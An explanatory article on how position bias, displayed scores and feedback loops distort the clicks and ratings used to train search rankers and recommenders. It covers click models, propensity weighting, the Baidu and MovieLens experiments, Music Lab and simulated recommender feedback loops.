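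The researchers suggested reading clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably prefer the third. In the first group of students, such comparisons agreed with the judges 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. However, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that these comparisons always favor a lower result over a higher one, so a system trained on them tends to reverse the order on the page.

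### The position-based click model

The position-based model treats a click as the outcome of two steps: the user examines the result, then finds it relevant. If $e_k$ is the chance that a user examines rank $k$, and $\rho_{qd}$ is the chance that page $d$ is relevant to someone who types query $q$, then

$$P(\text{click}\mid q,d,k)=e_k\,\rho_{qd}.$$

The model is also used outside web search. For example, *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) applies it to the grid of results on the travel site Viator.

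Suppose users examine rank 1 with probability 0.9 and rank 5 with probability 0.3. The page at rank 1 has a relevance of 0.2, and the page at rank 5 has a relevance of 0.5. Their click rates are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the less relevant page has the higher click rate. A search engine that ranks by click rate will keep that page on top, however many searches it records. If the pages swapped places, the more relevant page would have a click rate of 0.45 and the other 0.06, for a total of 0.51 clicks per search instead of 0.33.

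Dividing each click rate by examination gives 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 and 0.15/0.3 = 0.5, the true relevances. This is inverse propensity weighting, with examination as the propensity. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel use it to train a new ranker on an old ranker's logs. They score a ranker $S$ by the ranks it gives to relevant pages, where a lower total is better, and estimate that score from $n$ logged searches as

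$$\hat R(S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{d\ \text{clicked in search}\ i}\frac{\text{rank of } d \text{ under } S}{e_{k(d)}},$$

where $k(d)$ is the rank at which the user saw the page. A click at rank 5 counts 3.3 times and a click at rank 1 counts 1.1 times. Pages without clicks drop out of the sum, so the analyst never has to decide whether users disliked a page or didn't see it. Only the ratios between examination probabilities matter, because multiplying them all by a constant does not change which ranker scores best.

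The method can also tolerate accidental clicks on irrelevant pages. If users who examine a page are equally likely to click by mistake at every rank, these clicks change the estimated scores but, with enough data, not which ranker scores best. Trust bias breaks this condition, because users who examine an irrelevant page are then more likely to click it by mistake at the top than lower down.

### Measuring examination

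An operator can measure examination by randomly choosing some searches and swapping the pages at ranks 1 and 5 before showing the results. Because the choice is random, the pages that started at rank 1 are equally relevant on average whether they stay or move. If their average relevance is 0.4, they get click rates of 0.36 at rank 1 and 0.12 at rank 5. The rate at rank 5 divided by the rate at rank 1 is one third, which equals $e_5/e_1$ and would be the same for any other average relevance.

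Users whose results are swapped get a worse ranking. If pages from rank 5 have an average relevance of 0.2, a swap reduces clicks on the two positions from 0.42 to 0.30 per search. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel argue that this is much less harmful than shuffling the whole list, and that an operator needs to do it for only a small share of searches. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues reply in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) that the loss can still be substantial, particularly for swaps between the top and a low rank.

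Their alternative, intervention harvesting, uses ranking changes the operator has already made. Companies often run A/B tests, which randomly assign searches to one of two rankers. If one ranker puts a page at rank 2 and the other puts it at rank 5, the random assignment works like a swap. The analyst compares clicks on such pages at the two ranks, weighting them in case one ranker handled more searches. The same query doesn't have to occur twice, because the analyst can compute where the other ranker would have put the page.

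The method requires the rankers to receive the same mix of queries and users. A/B tests ensure this by design, but the mix may differ between successive versions of a ranker, for example if one ran during the holidays and the next in January. Agarwal and colleagues report that the method gave better estimates than earlier ones on Arxiv Full-Text Search, a search engine for scientific papers, and on Google Drive's file search. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the method to cases where examination depends on the context of the search as well as on rank.

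### The test on arXiv search

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel first tested their weighted ranker in simulation. They generated clicks for queries from a Yahoo! dataset with human relevance judgements, assuming that a user examines the result at rank $k$ with probability $1/k$. About a third of the clicks were on irrelevant pages. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted ranker approached the accuracy of a ranker trained on all the human judgements, while a ranker trained on raw clicks barely improved. The raw-click ranker did better than the weighted one on small samples, where large weights add a lot of random error.

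They also gave the weighted ranker wrong examination probabilities. It still did better than a ranker trained on raw clicks when they overestimated examination at low ranks, but underestimating it could be harmful because that gives too much weight to clicks far down the page.

The live test took place on Arxiv Full-Text Search, according to a later summary with the same title, *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2018). For seven days, the researchers swapped the top result with the result at a random rank from 1 to 21. The lowest examination probability they estimated was about 12% of the level at rank 1. They smoothed the estimates by mixing in the ordinary click rate at each rank. This probably made position bias look somewhat too strong, because lower results are usually also less relevant.

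They then trained a weighted and an unweighted ranker on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days with the site's hand-tuned ranker. To compare two rankers, they merged the two sets of results into one list and counted the clicks on each ranker's results. With this method, called interleaving, neither ranker benefits from better positions.

| Weighted ranker compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
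|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| Ranker trained on raw clicks | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Excluding ties, the weighted ranker won 64% of the queries against the hand-tuned ranker and 61% against the unweighted one. Chance would rarely produce differences this large (p = 0.001 and 0.006). The test measured which results users click when neither ranker is favored, and these may not be the results an expert would call relevant.

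### The tests on Baidu's log

Baidu, a Chinese search engine, released a much larger log from April 2022, with 1.2 billion searches and expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. The team that released the log ran the first experiments on it, and four correction methods did no better overall than training on raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found problems with those experiments. The team had taken its examination probabilities from a software library instead of estimating them from the log, and a random ordering of the results scored higher than all the trained models.

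Hager and colleagues cleaned the data and repeated the comparison. They estimated how a result's position affects whether users examine it, using three versions of intervention harvesting and a method that models relevance directly. All four estimates showed a strong bias towards the top ranks. Correcting for this bias improved click prediction but did little to bring the models' rankings closer to the experts' ratings.

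The table shows some of their results as discounted cumulative gain, a score that is higher when the first ten results include highly rated pages, especially near the top. The small models used fixed numerical summaries of the text, while the language models learned from the text itself. The two-tower model has one neural network for relevance and another for examination, trained together.

| Training method | Small model | Language model |
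|---|---|---|
| Each result scored separately, raw clicks | 7.55 | 7.25 |
| Each result scored separately, propensity weights | 7.44 | 6.30 |
| Each result scored separately, two-tower model | 7.64 | 7.46 |
| Whole list scored together, raw clicks | 7.84 | 8.48 |
| Whole list scored together, propensity weights | 7.89 | 7.45 |

Scoring the whole list together helped more than correcting for position with propensity weights, which lowered the score in three of the four comparisons. One language model trained with these weights did worse than a random order, which scored 6.69. BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by the query words they contain, scored 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks, including small models that received the BM25 score as an input.

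This does not mean that position bias is harmless. The experts may have valued different things from the users, who had particular needs and were often in the middle of a longer search. The models also learned only from results that Baidu had shown in its top ten, while the experts also rated pages from the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant. A formula that counts matching words may be good at rejecting such pages, but the models' training data included few of them. These differences affect corrected and uncorrected models alike, though, so they don't fully explain why the correction added so little.

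### When position and relevance move together

Another possible explanation is that Baidu's existing ranker already put relevant pages at the top, where users also look most, so both factors in the click model rise and fall together. In simulations, researchers commonly use a weak ranker to collect the clicks. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel trained theirs on 1% of the human judgements. They also generated the clicks from the same position-based model that their correction assumes.

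If every page always appears at the same rank, clicks can't separate examination from relevance. The click rates of 0.18 and 0.15 in the earlier example fit examination probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 with relevance of 0.2 and 0.5. They fit equally well with an examination probability of 0.6 at both ranks and relevance of 0.3 and 0.25. The pages should be swapped only if the first explanation is right, and more clicks in the same order can't show whether it is. Showing the first page at rank 5 would distinguish the two explanations, because its click rate there would be 0.06 under the first and 0.18 under the second.

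Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out how much movement between ranks the two-tower model needs. If the model has a separate relevance score for each page and query, some pages must appear at more than one rank, and these shared pages must link all the ranks, directly or through a chain. If pages move only within ranks 1 to 5 and within ranks 6 to 10, the model cannot compare the two halves of the list. A model that predicts relevance from page features can do without this movement if similar pages appear at different ranks. This works less well with many features, because fewer pages are alike, and with very flexible networks, which can give similar pages quite different scores.

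They also proved that if the model can separate the factors and describe users' behaviour exactly, an old ranker that performs well does no harm. If the model can't describe behaviour exactly, the old ranker can make its errors worse. Suppose the old ranker favours recently updated pages, but the new model has no information about dates and so can't distinguish two particular pages. The recent one has a relevance of 0.6 and appears at rank 1, while the old one has a relevance of 0.3 and appears at rank 5. With the same examination probabilities as before, their click rates are 0.54 and 0.09. The new model attributes the whole difference to position, so it estimates that users examine rank 1 six times as often as rank 5, when the true ratio is three.

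The correction is then too large. For example, another page with a relevance of 0.3 at rank 1 has a click rate of 0.27, and one with a relevance of 0.2 at rank 5 has a click rate of 0.06. Counting each click at rank 5 six times raises the second rate to 0.36, which puts the less relevant page first. The correction underestimates how often users examine low ranks, the same error that proved harmful in the 2016 simulations. A random swap would avoid this error because it compares the same page at both ranks.

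Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke found this kind of error in simulations based on data from the search engine Bing. In one, the old ranker used 136 features and the new model used only 100. The estimates of examination were further from the truth when the simulated engine shuffled its results less often. They also found that some earlier simulations had exaggerated the harm from good rankers. Those studies had created a strong ranker by sorting pages by the experts' ratings, which no model could fully predict from the available features.

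As a remedy, they used inverse propensity weighting with a different propensity, the probability that the old ranker would show that page at that rank. This reduced the extra error when the engine sometimes shuffled its results, but could not help when it never shuffled them. More features and flexibility would make the model more accurate but, without random swaps, would also make it harder to separate relevance from position.

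This may not explain the Baidu results. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues thought the log probably contained enough movement between ranks, because their four estimates of examination agreed. But three of those estimates rely on the same pages appearing at different ranks, and the researchers suspect that Baidu moved those pages for reasons missing from the log. If so, the condition for intervention harvesting fails, and the estimates could be wrong even though they agree. The models that best matched the experts also tended to reproduce Baidu's original order, which is consistent with its ranker having left little to improve.

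An operator could at least try to find out how uncertain its estimates are. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, note that the leading methods give a single value for each examination probability and relevance, even though many combinations may fit the clicks equally well. Their model instead gives a range of plausible values for each. They acknowledge that, in theory, their training method can shrink these ranges to single points, and they describe the approach as a useful approximation. The model also treats the ranges as independent, so it cannot express the trade-off in the example, where a higher examination probability at rank 1 requires a lower relevance for the page shown there.

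## Film ratings, song downloads and comment votes: people see a score before they give one

Many sites show a score next to the place where people enter their own. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, collected examples from Netflix, Rotten Tomatoes and the film database IMDb. A displayed score can change how people react to an item, whereas a result's position on a search page mostly affects whether they click on it. When the score is the system's own prediction, Adomavicius and colleagues call the resulting shift in ratings "preference pollution". This shift would occur even if every user rated every item, so inverse propensity weighting does not correct for it.

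### Re-rating films on MovieLens

MovieLens is a free film recommender run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. Its users have little reason to misreport their tastes, because honest ratings get them better recommendations. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) used the site to test whether seeing a predicted rating affects the rating a user then gives.

Researchers asked users to rate films they had already rated. Users who saw no prediction gave the same rating about 60% of the time, according to Sami (2009), in *Lecture 11*, a set of university course slides. Other users saw a number presented as a prediction but based on their own earlier rating. The researchers randomly left this number unchanged or raised or lowered it by one point. Users tended to rate higher than before if the number was too high and lower if it was too low. When it was accurate, they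 repeated their old ratings more often.

Each user's earlier rating serves as the baseline, and the random choice means the result can't be explained by better films having higher predictions. Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, so a site that inflated its scores might lose its users' trust. But a user who senses that the predictions are wrong doesn't necessarily know how far to correct her rating of a particular film.

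The users had watched these films before the experiment, in some cases perhaps years before. Someone who barely remembers a film may treat the predicted rating as a reminder, so the experiment did not show whether people would also follow a prediction about a film they had just seen.

### Ratings given straight after viewing

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, collected ratings immediately after viewing. An earlier account, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), describes the first of these experiments in detail. The analysis covers 206 paid participants who watched the same 24-minute episode of a little-known situation comedy, which none of them had seen before. Before rating it, most of them read that a recommender system expected them to give it 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The researchers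 had made up both numbers and assigned them at random. A control group of 29 saw no number.

The researchers also varied how trustworthy the system sounded. Some participants read "Our recommender system thinks that you would rate the show" followed by a number of stars. Others read that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative.

Ratings moved towards the displayed number, and the effect depended on how reliable the system seemed. A second experiment replaced the invented numbers with predictions from a working recommender, which the researchers raised or lowered. A third used jokes and altered the predictions by different amounts for the same person. Ratings shifted in proportion to the alteration. Across experiments with films, television programmes, songs and jokes, Adomavicius and colleagues found an average shift of about 0.35 stars for each star of alteration.

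Participants in a laboratory may not care much what rating they give, so the same group tested whether the effect survives when money is at stake. They sold digital songs to participants, who named their own price between 0 and 99 cents. Raising the displayed prediction by one star increased what people were willing to pay by almost 20%. The effect remained when participants had to sample the song before naming a price.

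Most of these experiments come from one research group, and they cover single sessions with cheap digital goods. Little research has tested whether the shift persists if people rate an item a day or a month after they see its predicted rating. On a real service, people may wait at least that long between choosing a film and rating it, although a site that shows the prediction again beside the rating stars removes the delay between seeing the prediction and rating the film.

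### Changing the display

The 2019 study tested whether other displays would cause a smaller shift. A working recommender predicted how each participant would rate a set of jokes, and the researchers raised or lowered some predictions by one star and left others unchanged. When participants saw no prediction for a joke, their average rating was within 0.005 stars of the average prediction, so the recommender did not predict too high or too low on average.

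The table compares the ratings people gave after seeing raised and lowered predictions, measuring each rating from the recommender's original prediction. The raised and lowered predictions are two stars apart, so half of each gap in ratings is the shift per star of change in the prediction.

| Display | Gap between raised and lowered (stars) | Shift per star |
|---|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 | 0.40 |
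| Vague number | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Star symbols only | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Star symbols with a number | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Binary display | 0.45 | 0.22 |

All seven displays shifted ratings. The binary display had the smallest effect, possibly because it has only two possible values, so a one-star change in the prediction often doesn't change what it shows. In a regression that controlled for differences between participants, only the binary display and the vague graphic had significantly smaller effects than the precise number. Vagueness itself made no detectable difference to the size of the effect.

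Recommending items without scores may avoid the effect. Adomavicius and colleagues describe experiments with top-N lists, which name a fixed number of items as the best for a user. Lists that showed a predicted rating for each item shifted users' ratings as usual, while lists without ratings had no discernible effect. This was true of both personalised lists and lists based on average ratings. Unlike in the table, the researchers compared lists labelled as recommendations with lists that had no such label. They could also have missed a small effect.

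Without the scores, a user cannot see whether the service predicts that she will love the first film on the list or merely tolerate it. The list still affects which films she watches and rates, so leaving out the scores does not reduce selective rating.

### Why ratings follow the display

An irrelevant number can affect a person's judgement, an effect usually called anchoring. In a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations after a wheel of fortune had landed on a number. Higher numbers led to higher guesses.

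One explanation of anchoring is that people who are unsure of their answer start from the number they were shown and stop adjusting at the first plausible one. This fits the MovieLens users, who had to recall an opinion. It fits less well when people have just watched an episode or heard a joke, though even then they may hesitate between three stars and four. A related explanation is that a high score reminds people of a film's good parts, but this also explains ratings from old memories better than ratings from fresh ones.

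Simply reusing the number when the answer is on the same scale can explain at most part of the effect, because the effect also appeared in the song experiment, where the prediction was in stars and the answer in cents. A matching format does seem to strengthen the effect. In a second experiment with jokes, Adomavicius and colleagues varied both the display and the way participants entered their ratings. The gap between raised and lowered predictions averaged about 0.75 stars when both were numeric or both were graphic, and about 0.52 when the formats differed.

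People may also treat the prediction as evidence. The 2013 experiments support this because the same number had different effects under the two descriptions, so its size alone can't explain the effect. These explanations can all be partly right, which makes the effect harder to remove with a single change to the display.

These results don't settle whether seeing a score changes how much people enjoy an item or only what they report. If a high score leads a viewer to expect a good comedy and she laughs more as a result, her higher rating accurately reflects her enjoyment. A service that will keep showing predictions might even want to estimate her enjoyment with the prediction shown. A change in enjoyment can't explain the MovieLens result, because those users had watched the films long before they saw the altered number. For new items, both effects are possible. The experiments collected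 one rating or price per item in a single session, so they provide little evidence about lasting changes in taste.

### The effect on measured accuracy

The shift also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Let $v$ be the rating a viewer would give without a prediction, $p$ the displayed prediction and $a$ the strength of the pull. A linear shift towards the display gives the reported rating

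$$r=v+a(p-v),$$

so the recorded error is

$$p-r=(1-a)(p-v).$$

Suppose a viewer's true liking is 3 stars, the site shows a predicted rating of 4, and $a=0.35$. She reports 3.35, so the prediction appears to be off by 0.65 stars when it is actually off by 1. If the site accepts only whole stars, the average is still 3.35 when 35 out of 100 such viewers give 4 stars and the rest give 3. The formula assumes that a correct prediction does not change the rating, which the experiments did not test for each viewer.

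Many studies report squared error, which shrinks further. If the pull is the same for everyone, the recorded mean squared error is only 0.65² ≈ 42% of the true one. A company that starts displaying its predictions could therefore cut its measured squared error by more than half without improving the recommender.

The distortion also affects comparisons between recommenders. Suppose an old recommender and a new one are equally accurate, each with a true mean squared error of 1, but viewers have seen only the old one's predictions. Their ratings have moved towards the old recommender's mistakes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two recommenders' errors and neither is too high or too low on average, the recorded mean squared errors are

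$$\text{old: }(1-a)^2,\qquad \text{new: }1+a^2-2a\rho.$$

With $a=0.35$ and $\rho=0.8$, these are 0.42 and 0.56, so the old recommender appears clearly better. The new one's typical true error would have to be about 10% smaller for the two to score equally, or 45% smaller if their errors were unrelated.

If the operator records what it displayed and knows $a$, it can reverse the shift:

$$v=\frac{r-ap}{1-a}=\frac{3.35-0.35\times4}{0.65}=3.$$

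The operator can't estimate $a$ from ordinary logs, because a good recommender predicts high ratings for films that people would like anyway. If every prediction were perfect, $p$ would equal $v$ and the reported rating would be the same however strong the pull. The operator can estimate $a$ by randomly altering some predictions, as the experiments did. It can also hide predictions from a random group of users and use their ratings to test accuracy without the distortion.

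Even a good estimate of the average pull can be wrong for a particular person. Suppose a viewer whose true opinion is 3 sees a score of 4. If her own pull is 0.2, she reports 3.2, and correcting with the average of 0.35 gives 2.77, which is further from 3 than her uncorrected rating. Dividing by 0.65 in the correction also makes random errors in the ratings about 1.5 times as large.

The pull of earlier ratings may not be linear everywhere, either. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a 2017 algorithm based on the assumption that people move towards earlier ratings that are close to the item's quality and away from those that are far from it. The algorithm improved predictions somewhat, but nobody had yet confirmed the assumption in a laboratory or field experiment.

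### Music Lab: download counts

In an experiment with jokes, Adomavicius and colleagues found that showing people the average of others' ratings shifted their own ratings about as much as showing them a personal prediction. Showing both together had about the same effect as showing either alone. Unlike a single prediction, a public average or count changes with each new reaction, so one person's response becomes part of what the next person sees.

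In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied this process using a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, chose songs to hear, rated each from one to five stars while listening, and could then download it. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group that saw only band and song names. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

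The participants who saw download counts were divided into eight separate "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and the counts included only downloads from that world. The researchers could therefore observe eight outcomes for each song, instead of the single outcome seen in an ordinary market.

The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. If a song took 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 8% in a third, the differences would be 3, 3 and 6 percentage points, averaging 4. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and measured how much the shares differed between the two halves. The differences between worlds were larger. Downloads were also more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group.

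Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share in the independent group. Better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but otherwise almost any outcome was possible.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, they showed each participant the songs in a randomly ordered grid. The second time, they listed the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top in the worlds that showed download counts. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the second version. The researchers attribute this to a stronger social signal, but part of the change could be position bias, since popular songs also got the most visible places. The first version avoids that problem and still shows an effect of the counts.

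A high download count can make someone more likely to play a song and, after hearing it, more likely to download it. Comparing download shares does not separate these two effects, so the experiment is better evidence about success in a market than about how people judge a song they have heard.

A large number of downloads does not guarantee a good estimate of a song's quality. In a simple model, two equally good songs each start with one download, and every new listener picks a song with probability equal to its current share of downloads. The shares settle as listeners arrive, but the first song's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Half the time, one of the two songs ends up with more than three quarters of the downloads. An analyst who saw only one such market would find a stable share after 10,000 downloads and might conclude that the more popular song was better.

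Real listeners also judge songs for themselves, so social influence is weaker than in the model. But Salganik and colleagues expect it to be much stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because advertising and media attention add to it. Their participants could take part only once, couldn't share opinions and had only 48 songs to choose from.

### Random votes on comments

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran an experiment on a working website where users discuss news and vote each other's comments up or down. According to Science News' *Online ‘likes’ multiply themselves*, the experiment covered all comments posted over five months. As each comment appeared, the researchers randomly gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. This let them tell whether comments with high early scores keep doing well because of the scores or because the comments are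 good.

The first person to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untreated comment. This increase is relative, so if 5 in 100 viewers would normally vote a comment up, about 6.6 would do so after the extra vote. Viewers did not compensate by voting these comments down more often, and the comments' final scores averaged 25% higher.

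The extra down-vote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people added to the negative score while others corrected it with an up-vote, and in the long run the two responses cancelled out. False up-votes would therefore do more lasting damage to the scores on a site like this than false down-votes, so someone who wants to manipulate them would gain more by promoting a comment than by attacking a rival's.

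The asymmetry may not apply to other kinds of feedback. In the joke experiments, lowered predictions reduced ratings under all seven displays, sometimes by more than raised predictions increased them. A down-vote may seem more unfair to a comment's author than a low predicted rating for a joke, but these experiments don't test that explanation.

An extra vote could raise later scores without changing anyone's opinion, for example by attracting people who usually vote up. The researchers could check for this because they observed the same users repeatedly, including when they didn't vote. Taylor reports that the treatments drew attention to comments and increased voting, but the team found little evidence that the treatments attracted different kinds of voters. The proportion of up-votes changed within groups of users, and he concludes that changed opinions account for at least part of the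 effect.

### How later users correct early errors

False popularity can fade if later users still judge for themselves. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 experiment by Salganik and Watts, tested this in another online music market, with 12,207 participants. The researchers inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered.

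The linear shift gives some idea of the speed of such corrections for star ratings. Suppose a film deserves an average of 3 stars but its first rating is a fake 5. Each later viewer sees the current average and moves 35% of the way towards it from her own opinion, which is 3 on average. If $e_n$ is the amount by which the average of $n$ ratings is expected to exceed 3, then

$$e_{n+1}=\frac{n+0.35}{n+1}\,e_n.$$

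After 100 ratings, the average is still about 0.11 stars too high, compared with 0.02 stars if viewers ignored the displayed score. The fake rating's effect fades because each viewer gives some weight to her own opinion, but this takes many more ratings than it would if viewers ignored the score.

An item that gets only a few reactions may never get enough to outweigh a misleading early score. Readers may move on from a news comment long before enough of them have voted, which could be one reason the extra up-vote still affected final scores.

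### When the displayed score is informative

A shift towards a displayed score is not always a mistake. Suppose a viewer half remembers a film and would give it 3 stars, while the recommender predicts 4 from the ratings of people with similar taste. If both are imperfect guides to how much she enjoyed the film, combining them should give a better estimate than her memory alone. When the two errors are independent and average zero, the best weight for the prediction is

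$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_p^2},$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the typical error of her memory and $\sigma_p$ that of the prediction. A weight of 0.35 is exactly right if the prediction's typical error is 1.36 times that of her memory.

This is more plausible because about 40% of the MovieLens users' ratings changed even without a prediction on the screen, and because people take account of how reliable a recommender seems. The argument is weaker for a joke someone has just heard, because she should know better than the recommender whether she found it funny.

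The researchers chose the alterations at random, so the alterations contained no information and any shift they caused was an error. Participants didn't know this and may have been following a habit that works well with honest predictions. If so, the experiments measure how much weight people give to a score, not how much harm it does in normal use.

*The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned experiment on MovieLens to test directly for the informational effect. Users would say what rating they expected to give films they hadn't seen, and how certain they were, before and after the site recommended some of those films. Moving a user's expectation towards the site's prediction and making her more certain would together suggest that she had treated the recommendation as information. GroupLens, the research group that runs MovieLens, later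 released a dataset of such expected ratings, collected between March 2023 and May 2024.

Even if the displayed score improves each rating, it causes a problem for anyone who uses the ratings as data. The recommender already has a prediction of 4, so the useful new information is the viewer's independent opinion, 3. With a weight of 0.35 on the prediction, the best combined estimate is 3.35. But if she has already combined the two and reports 3.35, a system that treats her rating as independent will combine it with 4 again and get about 3.58.

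The same double counting makes public averages look more certain than they are. Suppose many people rate a film in turn, and each moves 35% of the way from her own opinion towards the current average. The random error of the final average is then about 19% larger than if everyone had rated independently, but the individual ratings lie closer together. An analyst who calculates the margin of error from the spread of the ratings in the usual way will therefore get a figure too small by a factor of about 1.8.

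## Recommenders retrained on the behaviour they caused

Most services retrain their recommenders regularly, and much of the new data comes from people reacting to earlier recommendations. This feedback loop can mislead a service even if nobody's taste changes and no displayed score sways anyone's judgement, because the recommender still determines which reactions the service can record.

### Recommend, record, retrain

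Suppose a streaming service has two new series. Half of all viewers would like the first and 60% would like the second, and these shares never change. The service shows each series to one viewer, records whether they liked it, and from then on recommends the series with the higher share of likes so far. There is a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that the weaker series gets a like and the better one doesn't, which gives the weaker series a score of 100% and the better one 0%. The weaker series' score soon falls to about 50%, but it can never reach 0% because one viewer liked it, so the service never shows the better series again, however often it retrains.

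The service's predictions look accurate throughout, since it predicts that half of viewers will like the series it recommends and about half do. The reactions it lacks are also missing at random, in the sense used for the music ratings, because it chose what to show using only recorded reactions. But it has only one reaction to the better series, and having more viewers doesn't produce another.

When recommendations are personalised, the loop can also hide differences between people. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes one user who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. If the service starts with drama, both users rate it highly, so the service keeps recommending drama and treats their tastes as the same. If it had recommended films at random, it would eventually have shown both of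 them a science fiction film, and their ratings would have revealed the difference.

### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Outside such examples, nobody knows users' true tastes, so researchers often study the loop with simulated users. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users, each with a fixed value between 0 and 1 for every item. Users know 98% of an item's value on average before they choose. At each step, a user multiplies each item's known value by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's rank in the recommendations, and picks the item with the highest result. An item with a known value of 0.2 in first place therefore beats an item with a known value of 1 in tenth place, since $10^{-0.8}\approx 0.16$. No user picks the same item twice, and ten new items arrive at every step.

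The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender. One ranks items by popularity, one matches item attributes to a user's past choices (content filtering), one suggests what a user's contacts chose (social filtering), and one uses matrix factorisation. They added two benchmarks, a random order and an ideal recommender that ranks items by their true value to the user. In one version of the simulation, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps, and observed the next 50. In the other, they retrained it at each of 90 steps, after ten start-up steps.

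To measure similarity, they paired each user with the user the recommender represented as most similar. They divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. People with similar tastes should share some items, so they subtracted the overlap the same users had under the ideal recommender.

When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. When they were trained repeatedly, the difference kept growing for every recommender except the random one. Random pairs of users also became more alike, most under the popularity ranking and least under content filtering.

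Users got no matching gain in the value of what they consumed. Those who did worst compared with the ideal recommender generally also had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a model with few dimensions describes them poorly. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation distributed consumption less evenly across items, so overlap between users is different from concentration on a few hits.

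Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, started instead from the real purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months and retrained each one monthly. With a fixed probability, which they call the adoption rate, a user picked from the recommender's top 20 items. Otherwise the user picked from a mixture of generally popular items (40%), items from their own history (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%).

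At the end of the 24 months, users with higher adoption rates had mostly spread their own consumption more evenly across items, slightly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. On Amazon, however, total purchases became concentrated on fewer items. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration and is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all the sales. For one recommender, it rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The average overlap between Amazon customers' purchases more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders. On Last.fm, overlap rose by at most about 15%, because the site has far more items per user and so less chance of overlap.

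Barlacchi and colleagues also tracked each simulation month by month, and found that individual users' consumption became less even over time at all adoption rates. They attribute this to the feedback loop, but it also happened at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignore the recommender. The decline at that rate must come from the rule for users' own choices, which favours popular items and items the user has consumed before. The researchers also updated that rule each month from the simulated behaviour, so users' tastes are not strictly fixed. The differences between adoption rates are therefore better evidence of the recommender's effect than the trend over time.

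### From simulations to live services

A simulation's results depend heavily on how its users choose and react. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, each simulated user picks one of 30 recommended items at random. The user's rating is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 stars and a standard deviation of 0.3, whatever the item. Such a simulation can show whether recommendations drift towards popular items, but not whether users are worse off, because they like everything about equally. Chaney and colleagues do model how much users value items, but they note that their model leaves out boredom, so a simulated user values a tenth similar thriller as much as the first.

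Simulations can therefore show that a feedback loop is enough to make users more alike under certain rules of behaviour. They can't show how large the effect is on Netflix or YouTube, where people also search, follow friends' advice and leave. Live experiments could measure it, but there are few. Krauth (2022) explains in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* that they require intrusive changes to large software systems and may cost the company revenue, and that most outside researchers have no access to the data. The live experiments that Barlacchi and colleagues review had conflicting results. In some, recommendations broadened what each person consumed while concentrating total demand, and in others they narrowed individual consumption.

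### Performative prediction

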